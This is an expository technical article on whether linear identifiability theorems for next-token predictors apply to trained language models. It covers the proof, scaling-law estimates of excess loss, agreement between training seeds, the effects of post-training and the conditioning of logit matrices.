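# Do identifiability theorems apply to trained language models?

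## What do identifiability theorems prove about next-token predictors?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the data the same probabilities. Enough data would then determine every parameter. Neural networks are far from identifiable in this sense. For example, swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers who study identifiability in deep learning therefore ask whether two networks that behave alike must also have the same representations, which are the vectors a network computes from its inputs.

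One theorem proves that if two language models give the same probability to every possible next piece of text, their final-layer vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map, meaning a rotation, stretch or shear of the whole space that loses no information.

This matters to researchers who find directions in these vectors that track, for instance, which language a sentence is in. If two models could behave identically and still arrange their vectors in unrelated ways, such a finding might hold for one model and no other. The theorem rules out unrelated arrangements for ideal predictors that behave identically. Trained models match neither the text nor one another exactly, they learned from finite data, and their training stopped short of the optimum. Whether anything like the theorem holds for them is a separate and harder question.

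### How a language model scores the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a context x (the tokens so far), it assigns a probability to every token y that could come next. The network first turns the context into a vector of M numbers, the embedding f(x), which it computes at its last layer. The model also stores a vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

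p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that GPT-2, GPT-3 and several other well-known models fit this formula. Models that also add a fixed bias to each token's logit still fit the formula, since one can append a constant 1 to the embedding and the bias to the token's vector.

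Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Text is not fully predictable, so no model can reach zero loss on fresh text. The minimum is the entropy of the text, and the amount by which a model's loss exceeds it is called excess loss. For a single context, the excess loss equals the KL divergence, which is the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

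Suppose three tokens can follow some context, with true probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model gives them logits 1, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The model's cross-entropy is 0.908 nats, the entropy of the true distribution is 0.898, and the KL divergence is the difference, about 0.010. KL divergence can also compare two models, with one model's probabilities used in place of the true ones.

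Two models' embeddings have no axes in common, so comparing them takes a different kind of measure. Canonical correlation analysis, which Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds one direction in each model's space such that the contexts' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations is the mean canonical correlation. It is 1 when an invertible linear map turns one set of vectors into the other, and 0 when the two sets are entirely uncorrelated. The score gives equal weight to every direction, including those along which the embeddings barely vary, and Roeder and colleagues warn that noise in such directions can correlate by accident. A common remedy is to compute the score using only the directions of greatest variation.

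### The theorem and its proof

The theorem comes from work on nonlinear independent component analysis, the attempt to recover hidden source signals from an unknown and possibly nonlinear mixture of them. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proved in 2018 that a certain kind of classifier recovers such sources up to a linear map and a shift, provided that the mixing is invertible. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a related result in 2020 for energy-based models, which score how well an input and a condition fit together. Some of their conditions involve derivatives and so require continuous data. Roeder and colleagues dropped the hidden sources and compared two models with each other. Their conditions make sense for discrete tokens, so their result can cover language models.

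The cleanest statement comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), whose vectors have the same length M. Fix a reference token y₀. Suppose that the first model satisfies the diversity condition: its embeddings span the whole M-dimensional space, and so do the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between its token vectors. If the two models give equal probabilities to every token in every context, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

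f(x) = A f′(x) for every context x, and

g(y) − g(y₀) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every token y.

This result is strong because the same matrix A works for every context, however irregular the functions f and f′ may be. For any single context, finding a matrix that maps one nonzero vector to another is trivial.

The proof needs nothing beyond linear algebra. Start with one context x and compare the probability of a token y with that of the reference token. The sum in the softmax formula is the same for both tokens, so it cancels in the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

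log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side depends only on the probabilities, which the two models share. The right sides must therefore agree as well:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Equal probabilities have given equal logit differences. Each token y supplies one linear equation of this kind, and M tokens supply M of them. Write the first model's M token differences as the rows of a square matrix L, and the second model's as the rows of L′. The equations become

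L f(x) = L′ f′(x).

Neither L nor L′ depends on x. Under the diversity condition, we can choose tokens so that the rows of L are linearly independent, which makes L invertible. Multiplying by L⁻¹ gives f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x), so the matrix in the theorem is A = L⁻¹L′.

The other half of the diversity condition implies that A is invertible. It guarantees M contexts whose embeddings f(x) are linearly independent. Since A maps the corresponding f′(x) to these M vectors, it has rank M and is therefore invertible. Substituting f(x) = A f′(x) into the equation for logit differences shows that Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) have the same inner product with every f′(x). Since the f′(x) also span the space, the two vectors are equal, which proves the claim about tokens.

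This version differs from the original in two details. Roeder and colleagues required both L and L′ to be invertible, whereas the argument above needs diversity from only one of the two models. They also stated the result for the token vectors themselves, which is slightly too strong. Adding a fixed vector b to every g(y) raises every logit in a given context by the same amount, f(x)·b, so no probability changes. A linear map cannot reproduce this shift because it sends the zero vector to zero. Nielsen and colleagues therefore determine the token vectors only up to a linear map and a common shift, which cancels when one takes differences between token vectors.

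### A two-dimensional example

Let M = 2 and let the vocabulary hold three tokens with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A context with embedding f(x) = (1, 2) gives them logits 1, 2 and 0, as in the earlier calculation. We get a second model by multiplying every embedding by the matrix diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and every token vector by the inverse, diag(1/2, 2). The embedding becomes (2, 1) and the token vectors become (1/2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The logits are 2 × 1/2 = 1, 1 × 2 = 2 and 0, so they and the probabilities are unchanged. The two matrices cancel in every other context too, so no test of the models' outputs could distinguish them.

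With the third token as the reference, the token differences form the identity matrix for the first model and diag(1/2, 2) for the second. The proof then gives A = diag(1/2, 2), the matrix that undoes the stretch.

The geometry has changed, though. If a second context has embedding (2, 1) in the first model, the two embeddings there have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. In the second model the embeddings are (2, 1) and (4, 1/2), so one is nearly twice as long as the other and the cosine is 0.94. The probabilities therefore do not fix lengths, angles or nearest neighbours. They do not fix single coordinates either, because A may mix all of them. Anything that an invertible linear map preserves does carry over. For example, parallel differences between embeddings stay parallel. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates to predict some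 property of the text, also works as well in the second model as in the first once its weights are adjusted.

The example also shows why diversity matters. Without the token whose vector is (0, 1), the only difference left is (1, 0), so the second coordinate of the embedding does not affect any logit. Two models could store different functions of the context there, even highly nonlinear ones, and still produce the same outputs. In general, a model needs at least M + 1 tokens to satisfy the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out what remains of the theorem without that condition.

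### Statistical and structural identifiability

Two models can learn the same representation without recovering the hidden variables that helped generate the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines agreement and recovery separately. A representation is statistically identifiable if any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss give the same representation up to a simple transformation, such as an invertible linear map. Independent training runs that reach the optimum then learn the same representation, up to that transformation. A representation is structurally identifiable if every optimal setting recovers a hidden variable u that helped generate the data, again up to a simple transformation.

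Both definitions have an approximate version, near-identifiability, which allows an error of at most ε instead of requiring exact agreement. Nelson and colleagues measure that error at the worst input, ignoring only sets of inputs with zero probability. This is stricter than averaging the error, because an average can stay small even when the error is large in rare contexts.

The statistical notion comes from textbook mathematical statistics, while the structural one comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within an assumed model could have produced the observed distribution. Structural identifiability implies the statistical kind for ordinary, bounded transformations, because two representations that both match u must match each other. The converse fails, and Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to data from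 a curve. For example, if y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6. Anyone who fits a line to unlimited data will find this one, so it is statistically identifiable, but it does not recover the curve.

The linear identifiability theorem is statistical, and its proof does not refer to the world, to meaning, or to the process that produced the text. A second family of theorems is structural. These theorems assume that hidden concepts, represented as unobserved variables, generate the words, and they derive conditions under which an ideal predictor's embeddings encode those variables up to a simple transformation. They need assumptions about how text arises that nobody can check by comparing two models.

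The theorem also applies only to the last layer, where the logits are a linear function of the vector. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues proved near-identifiability, with an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem itself has two conditions, equal distributions and diversity. Concluding that training will produce two models with equal distributions requires three more: unlimited data, a model class that contains the true distribution, and training that finds the optimum. Under these three conditions, every trained model ends up with the true distribution, because that distribution gives the lowest expected loss, and so all trained models have the same distribution.

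- The two models give equal probabilities to every token in every context. Very unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. Suppose that one model gives a token a chance of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. The logarithms differ by 6.9, which is a large gap between logits, yet if the first figure is correct the mistake costs the second model only about six millionths of a nat. The proof does get by with fewer equalities than the theorem demands, since M + 1 suitable tokens in each context are enough to fix the embeddings.

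- The diversity condition holds, so that embeddings and unembedding differences span the whole space.

- The data are unlimited. A real corpus is a finite sample, and most long contexts in it occur once, with a single continuation. Such a context reveals one token that can follow and almost nothing about the probabilities of the rest.

- Training reaches a global optimum. On a finite corpus there may not even be one. If each context has a single continuation, a flexible enough network can always lower its training loss a little further by raising the logit of the observed token, and the loss approaches zero without arriving.

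- The model class contains the true distribution. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. The length M of the vectors limits which distributions a model can express, and possibly no finite length would do. Besides, an exponential is never zero, so softmax gives some probability to every string of tokens, while some strings presumably never occur in real text at all.

Nelson and colleagues argue that the last assumption, that the model class contains the true distribution, is stronger than necessary. They require only that the class contain a unique best approximation to it. All optimal models then share that approximation, and the theorem still holds. This weakens the assumption, but their argument for uniqueness treats the token vectors as fixed, while a language model learns them along with its other parameters.

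A small example shows how uniqueness can then fail. Suppose there are three equally common contexts and three tokens, where each context favours its own token to the same degree and the other two tokens are equally likely. The model represents each context and each token with a single number (M = 1). Such a model can't do better than guessing evenly if it treats the three contexts symmetrically, so any best fit has to break the symmetry. Relabelling the contexts and tokens then gives another model with exactly the same loss. Both models are globally optimal and satisfy the diversity condition, but no rescaling turns the embeddings of one into those of the other. It is unclear whether such ties occur in real language models. Natural text lacks this exact symmetry, but the theory doesn't rule out near-ties.

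### What "in the limit" leaves open

Roeder and colleagues describe linear identifiability as a property that holds in the limit of infinite data and exact estimation. Their theorem does not show that more data and longer training bring embeddings steadily closer to linear agreement.

One problem is that a proof that disagreement vanishes in the limit doesn't show how fast it shrinks. Suppose the disagreement after n examples is 1/n under one training method and 1/ln n under another. Both approach zero, but the first falls to 0.01 after a hundred examples, while the second needs about 10⁴³, more than any model could be trained on.

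The proof can be rerun with imperfect models to see where the speed would have to come from. Let the chosen logit differences of the two models disagree by a small vector e(x). The equation L f(x) = L′ f′(x) picks up this error, and solving it gives

f(x) = A f′(x) + L⁻¹ e(x).

The size of L⁻¹ determines how much errors in the logits can grow in the embeddings. If the token differences in L point in clearly different directions, small errors stay small. If two of them are nearly equal, say (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), then L⁻¹ has entries as large as 100, and an error of 0.1 in one logit difference becomes an error of 10 in one coordinate of the embedding. The diversity condition guarantees that L has an inverse but doesn't limit how large that inverse can be.

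The logit errors also need not shrink as the loss improves. The theorem compares models that have already reached the limit. Extending it to models still approaching the limit would require a continuity result showing that models with similar predictions have embeddings related by a nearly linear map. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that no such result holds in general when KL divergence measures the difference in predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a distance between distributions that does control the embeddings. Roeder and colleagues found that similarity between trained models rose with data, model size and training time, but their theorem did not guarantee this.

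## How closely do trained language models match their data and one another?

The linear identifiability theorem applies to models with equal output distributions. Researchers usually expect this equality on the grounds that every model has learned the true distribution of text. They can measure how far apart two trained models are by comparing the probabilities the models assign in the same contexts, but they can only estimate how far a model is from the true distribution, because it is unknown.

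### Why nobody observes the excess loss

If p is the true probability of the next token and q is the model's, then −log q = −log p + log(p/q). Averaging over the text gives

loss = entropy of the text + excess loss.

A model's loss on fresh text is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence from the true distribution, and a test measures only the total. A loss of 1.94 nats per token could come from a perfect model of text whose entropy is 1.94, or from a flawed model of text whose entropy is 1.5. Calculating the entropy would require the true probabilities, which a finite corpus isn't enough to determine.

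Excess loss can't be negative, so every model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used this in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* to get a reference value for 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public training corpus. The lowest loss among their models was about 0.71 bits per byte, so the entropy is at most that. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's on the same text, the weaker model's excess loss is at least 0.1 nats. But there is no similar way to cap the best model's excess loss, so describing a model as "near-optimal" is always an estimate.

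### Estimates from scaling laws

The usual estimate comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. According to the paper, E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample. Applying the theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, that data are unlimited and that training is complete.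 A/N^α therefore estimates the loss added when the first assumption fails, and B/D^β does the same for the other two.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published coefficients give a size term of 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and a data term of 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163. The excess is the sum of the two terms, about 0.25 nats per token.

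That figure is now out of date. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and found that the original fit described them poorly. The original paper had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best coefficients. The table shows what each fit implies for Chinchilla, in nats per token.

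| Fit | Constant E | Size term | Data term | Excess | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| The same fit before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The predicted loss changes by about 2% from the first row to the last, while the excess falls by more than a third, so the runs constrain the total loss much better than they constrain how much of it is excess.

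Newer formulas make this problem worse. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced a formula called Farseer, which has nine coefficients and lets the effect of data depend on model size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, got better predictions in most tests with only six. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the team's own grid of 134 runs, the best k was about 0.31. The average error on three much larger held-out runs was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula and 4.0% for Farseer. The constant E dropped from 1.75 to 1.14 on the same runs.

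A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens falls well inside that grid. With the fitted coefficients that Videau and colleagues report, the Chinchilla formula splits its loss into 1.75 nats that even a perfect model would have and 0.89 nats of excess, for a total of 2.64. The new formula gives the same total loss but splits it into 1.14 and 1.50, so the two formulas differ by about 0.6 nats on how far the model is from perfect.

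On a second dataset, which Li and colleagues had assembled, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. With k below 1, the decaying term shrinks more slowly at large scale, so it can account for a flattening of the curve that the older formula can fit only with a high floor. A run large enough for the loss to level off would settle the question, but neither dataset has one. On the original Chinchilla data, the new formula is close to the old one and predicts about equally well, so the estimate of 0.16 is not obviously wrong, though it depends on the choice of formula.

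### Why the fitted constant is not the entropy

The constant E is the loss that a formula predicts for infinitely many parameters and infinite data, so it is an extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied how reliable such extrapolations are even when the formula is fixed. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. When the fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting procedure had missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. In a synthetic example, though, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

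The choice of runs can add to the ambiguity. Many researchers train every model on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so that D = cN. If α and β are also nearly equal, as they often are, the size and data terms merge into (A + B/c^α)/N^α. The runs then determine only the sum in the brackets, not how much of the loss comes from the model being too small and how much from it having seen too little text. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the fit is then ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the coefficients.

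Total loss is easier to forecast, at least with a careful recipe. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open Delphi suite, the developers predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation than the run itself. By contrast, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted and held-out runs grew. Even a correct forecast of the total loss does not determine the split.

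Even if we knew the limit exactly, it would be the lowest loss that one kind of model can approach, which could be higher than the entropy. A network that reads 2,048 tokens at a time can't use anything earlier in a long document, and a softmax over vectors of limited length may be unable to express the true distribution. The limit would include any loss these restrictions add. A fitted constant, however, can be too high or too low.

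### From excess loss to probabilities

An excess of 0.16 nats is hard to picture, but it implies a limit on how wrong the model's probabilities can be. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest disagreement they can have about the probability of any set of tokens. Pinsker's inequality says that

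total variation ≤ √(KL/2),

with the KL divergence in nats. In the earlier three-token example, the KL divergence was about 0.010, so the distance could be at most 0.07. The actual distance is 0.065.

Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages over contexts, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. An excess of 0.25 nats therefore allows an average distance of up to 0.35, and an excess of 0.16 nats allows up to 0.28. Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla could on average be putting as much as 28% of its probability on the wrong tokens, though the true figure may be much lower because the inequality gives only an upper bound.

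The excess would have to fall to 0.0002 nats to bring the ceiling down to 1%. If the corrected fit held at every scale, that would take more than a hundred million times as many parameters and as much data as Chinchilla used. Even then, the theorem's conclusion would not follow, because a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar embeddings.

### A test that does not need the entropy

We can check for an exact match without knowing the entropy. If a model had the true distribution, its own writing would be statistically the same as human writing, so its average −log q would be equal on both. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared these two averages for base models, which have learned only to predict text. The models came from four families and ranged from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each continued Wikipedia passages, short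 stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens.

The models failed because their own text had a higher average −log q than human text, and the gap widened as the text got longer. A model feeds each token it writes back into its context, so one odd choice can make the next one odder. Larger models did little better on prose. The error shrank roughly as the −0.13 power of model size in the newer model families and hardly at all in the older ones. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The error on code fell faster, with exponents between about −0.2 and −0.35.

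Cao and colleagues suggest that rare material explains the difference. If the i-th most common item in a corpus has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, the chance of producing an item that occurred only once in training falls as m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training examples. For words in prose, a is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely lowers this chance. For code, a is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3.

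The test is stricter than a loss measurement because it puts a model in contexts that people would rarely write. These contexts hardly affect the loss on human text, but they matter for the theorem, which requires equal probabilities in every context.

### Agreement between random seeds

Two models that don't match the text would still satisfy the theorem's conditions if they had the same errors. So it matters how much two training runs differ when only the random seed changes.

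*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how closely Pythia models trained with different seeds match one another. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, and the repeated runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The seed sets the network's initial parameters and the way the training text is shuffled into batches. Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each pair of models of the same size, they computed the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions and averaged it over the contexts of 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training and found four phases.

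Up to about step 16, the models have learned almost nothing and give nearly equal probability to every token, so they roughly agree. Between steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is but still largely ignore the context, and the divergence between seeds falls sharply. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use context, and the divergence rises sharply. It then declines slowly in the larger models, though faster the larger they are. In the smallest models it levels off, and they finish about as far apart as they were before training.

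The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions were diverging. Both can happen at once, as a small example with two equally common contexts and two tokens shows. The true probabilities of the tokens are 0.9 and 0.1 in the first context, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. Early on, two models both give each token a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. Each has an excess loss of 0.37 nats, and the divergence between them is zero. Later, one model has perfectly learned only the first context, and the other only the second. Each model's excess loss has halved to 0.18 nats, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.44 nats. Once both models have learned both contexts, the excess losses and the divergence are all zero.

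A falling loss is therefore no evidence, by itself, that two models are becoming more alike. Two models that match the data perfectly must agree with each other, but imperfect models can come to agree less as their losses fall.

Agreement also varied a lot from context to context, so an average over contexts can hide places where two models disagree badly. After step 256, the models' predictions stayed fairly close where the next token in the text was common, but diverged strongly where it was rare, ending up further apart than at the start of training. Predictions matched better before function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than before nouns, adjectives and verbs. Frequency still mattered in a regression that also accounted for part of speech. In a list of sample tokens, the divergence ranges from 0.01, just before the word fragment "ptions", to 2.9, just before "LEY", with middling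 values around 0.41.

Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the Pythia models on choosing between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They also found the last two phases in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words. However, their main sample is small and almost entirely English. It also includes seed 3 of the 410-million-parameter model, which van der Wal and colleagues identified as an outlier whose loss spiked during training. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs among the five runs at that size, so the largest models may match one another more closely than the results suggest.

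Kishino and colleagues left out both outliers and compared that model's other seven seeds. They used the probabilities that the models give to whole texts to estimate the divergence, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Fehlauer and colleagues. The divergence between seeds was about 0.11 bits per byte, roughly 15% of their upper bound on the entropy. Late in training, another 1,000 steps changed a single model by only about 0.02, so each run had nearly stopped changing while still differing from the others.

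The models also differ in their answers to test questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, even though most seeds ended with similar accuracy.

Disagreement between seeds also gives a lower bound on excess loss, even when the entropy is unknown. Suppose that two models are an average total variation distance of 0.2 apart. At least one must then be an average of 0.1 or more from the true distribution, so by Pinsker's inequality its excess loss is at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats.

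### Larger models

Few comparable measurements exist for the models in use today, which are far larger than 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at that size because of the computation required. They mention that another group trained ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints. The Delphi suite could now fill the gap, because Marin has released several seeds of its larger models, trained with between 10²¹ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. Anyone with enough hardware could repeat the comparison on them. For now, the idea that big models agree more closely is extrapolated from a trend among small ones. This is plausible, but the slow progress that Cao and colleagues found on prose is a reason for caution.

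### What post-training changes

All of this concerns base models. Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it as an assistant, and this post-training changes what counts as optimal.

One common step, supervised fine-tuning, still maximises the likelihood of text, but the text is now a collection of example answers. The theorem's reasoning carries over with that collection in place of the original corpus. Reinforcement learning is a bigger departure. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward r, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty, with weight b, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible distribution over answers is then proportional to

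p_start(answer) × exp(r(answer)/b).

When a model is trained on rewards with a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, the target distribution matches that of human text only if every answer earns the same reward. Two developers with different rewards have different target distributions, so their models would not agree even with unlimited data and perfect training. Without the penalty, even one developer may have no single target, because if two answers tie for the highest reward, a model that always gives one scores as well as a model that always gives the other.

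Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the models' output less varied and raised their loss on human text. The entropy of the text hadn't changed, so the whole increase was excess loss. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte, more than three times the gap between seeds of the small Pythia model.

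The linear identifiability theorem still holds for any two post-trained models with equal output distributions, since its proof does not depend on how the models were trained. But post-training removes the main reason to expect equal distributions. The structural theorems are even harder to apply to post-trained models, because they describe models that predict the text generated by the hidden concepts, and a model tuned for reward is no longer trained to do that.

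## Is real text varied enough for the theorems?

Linear identifiability requires diversity as well as equal output distributions. Diversity is a condition on the model's vectors, and text affects it only through the vectors that training produces. Even a model trained on the richest corpus can fail the condition by leaving some of its dimensions unused, so Nelson and colleagues recommend treating diversity as a condition on the model.

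### What the condition asks for

Vectors are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. In a model whose vectors have M entries, the condition requires M contexts with linearly independent embeddings f(x), and M tokens with linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀). Nielsen and colleagues also subtract a reference embedding from each f(x), which makes the condition slightly stricter but isn't needed for the proof. A model with a bias on each token can't satisfy the stricter version, because every f(x) has an entry fixed at 1, which the subtraction turns into 0.

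GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have between 768 and 1,600 entries, depending on model size. Even the largest version needs only 1,601 suitable tokens. Roeder and colleagues add that training starts from random vectors. If M + 1 random vectors have M entries each, the differences between one of them and the others are linearly dependent with probability zero, just as three random points almost never lie on one line. Training then moves the vectors, but only an exact coincidence would make these differences dependent.

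The same argument shows that the diversity condition is weak. If you scatter 50,000 points over a flat sheet and move each one off the sheet by a random distance of about a billionth of a millimetre, the points span three dimensions, although two describe them almost perfectly. A model could similarly satisfy the condition even if some of its dimensions hardly affect its predictions.

### Rank and conditioning

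The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, and a square matrix with full rank is invertible. Conditioning, which is separate from rank, describes how much the inverse magnifies errors.

With the earlier token differences (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), an embedding (a, b) gives logit differences of a and a + 0.01b, so an error of 0.01 in the second one shifts b by 1. The effect on the predictions is tiny. With three equally likely tokens, an error of this size in one logit raises the loss by about 0.00001 nats.

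A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The two here are about 1.41 and 0.0071, so an error in the logits can grow by a factor of up to 1/0.0071, or about 141. Invertibility requires only that the smallest singular value is not zero, but error bounds for nearly matching models depend on its size.

The example is harsher than a real model in one respect, because a real model's large vocabulary gives a choice of tokens. If another token has the difference (0, 1), its logit gives b directly and the magnification disappears. A fair test of conditioning therefore uses all the tokens.

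We also have to compare the error in b with how much b varies from one context to the next, because the size of the error depends on the choice of coordinates. The theorem lets us divide b by 100 and multiply the second coordinate of every token by 100. The token differences become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the same logit error now changes the new coordinate by only 0.01. An error of 1 in the original b is negligible if b varies by hundreds across contexts, but if b varies by about 1, the error is as large as the variation we are trying to measure.

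A measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates is more useful. The logits form a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token. Subtracting each row's average gives the centred logit matrix, which stays the same under every change of coordinates that the theorem allows. Directions with large singular values change the logits a lot from context to context, so two models with similar logits must encode roughly the same things in those directions, but they can encode quite different things in directions that change the logits by less than the two models' logits differ.

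### Measured spectra

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tracked the singular values of the unembedding matrix through the training of the Pythia models. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the values became increasingly even, and then one direction abruptly came to dominate. This change roughly coincided with a rise in the loss late in training. The values were more stable in the larger models. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the last-layer embeddings also came to point in similar directions.

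One dominant direction doesn't by itself make a model badly conditioned, since the others may still be comparable with one another. But Fehlauer and colleagues made most of their comparisons between seeds on the small Pythia models, which may not behave like larger ones.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a larger object, the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history (the beginning of a text), and each column pairs a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each entry is the model's centred logit for that token, given the history followed by the continuation. They took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation, giving about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns.

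The singular values fell approximately as a power law, with the i-th proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b, 0.561 for OLMo-1b, 0.563 for Mamba-1.4b, 0.565 for Gemma-1b and 0.573 for Llama-1b. Mamba is not a transformer, so the pattern is not limited to transformers. For OLMo-1b before training, α was 0.374.

The squared singular values, which fall as 1/i^(2α), add up to the total squared size of the matrix. If α is above 1/2, their sum converges, so a fixed number of directions can capture any given share of the total below 100%, however large the matrix grows. If α is below 1/2, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the matrix. The top 500 of the 10,000 directions hold about 81% of the squared size in the trained OLMo-1b and 42% in the untrained one, according to the fitted power laws.

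"Approximately low-rank" is a fair but loose description of this. With α = 0.561, halving the share left over in a very large matrix takes nearly 300 times as many directions. All five exponents are also close to the threshold, and Golowich and colleagues observed that they tend to fall slightly as the matrix grows, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for all possible histories.

On the fitted curve for OLMo-1b, the thousandth singular value is about 2% of the first. Two models whose predictions differ noticeably could share the leading directions and still have completely different thousandth directions. Golowich and colleagues found that the leading directions overlap between trained models far more than random ones would. When the distributions are exactly equal, however, the theorem fixes all M directions equally well, whether strong or weak.

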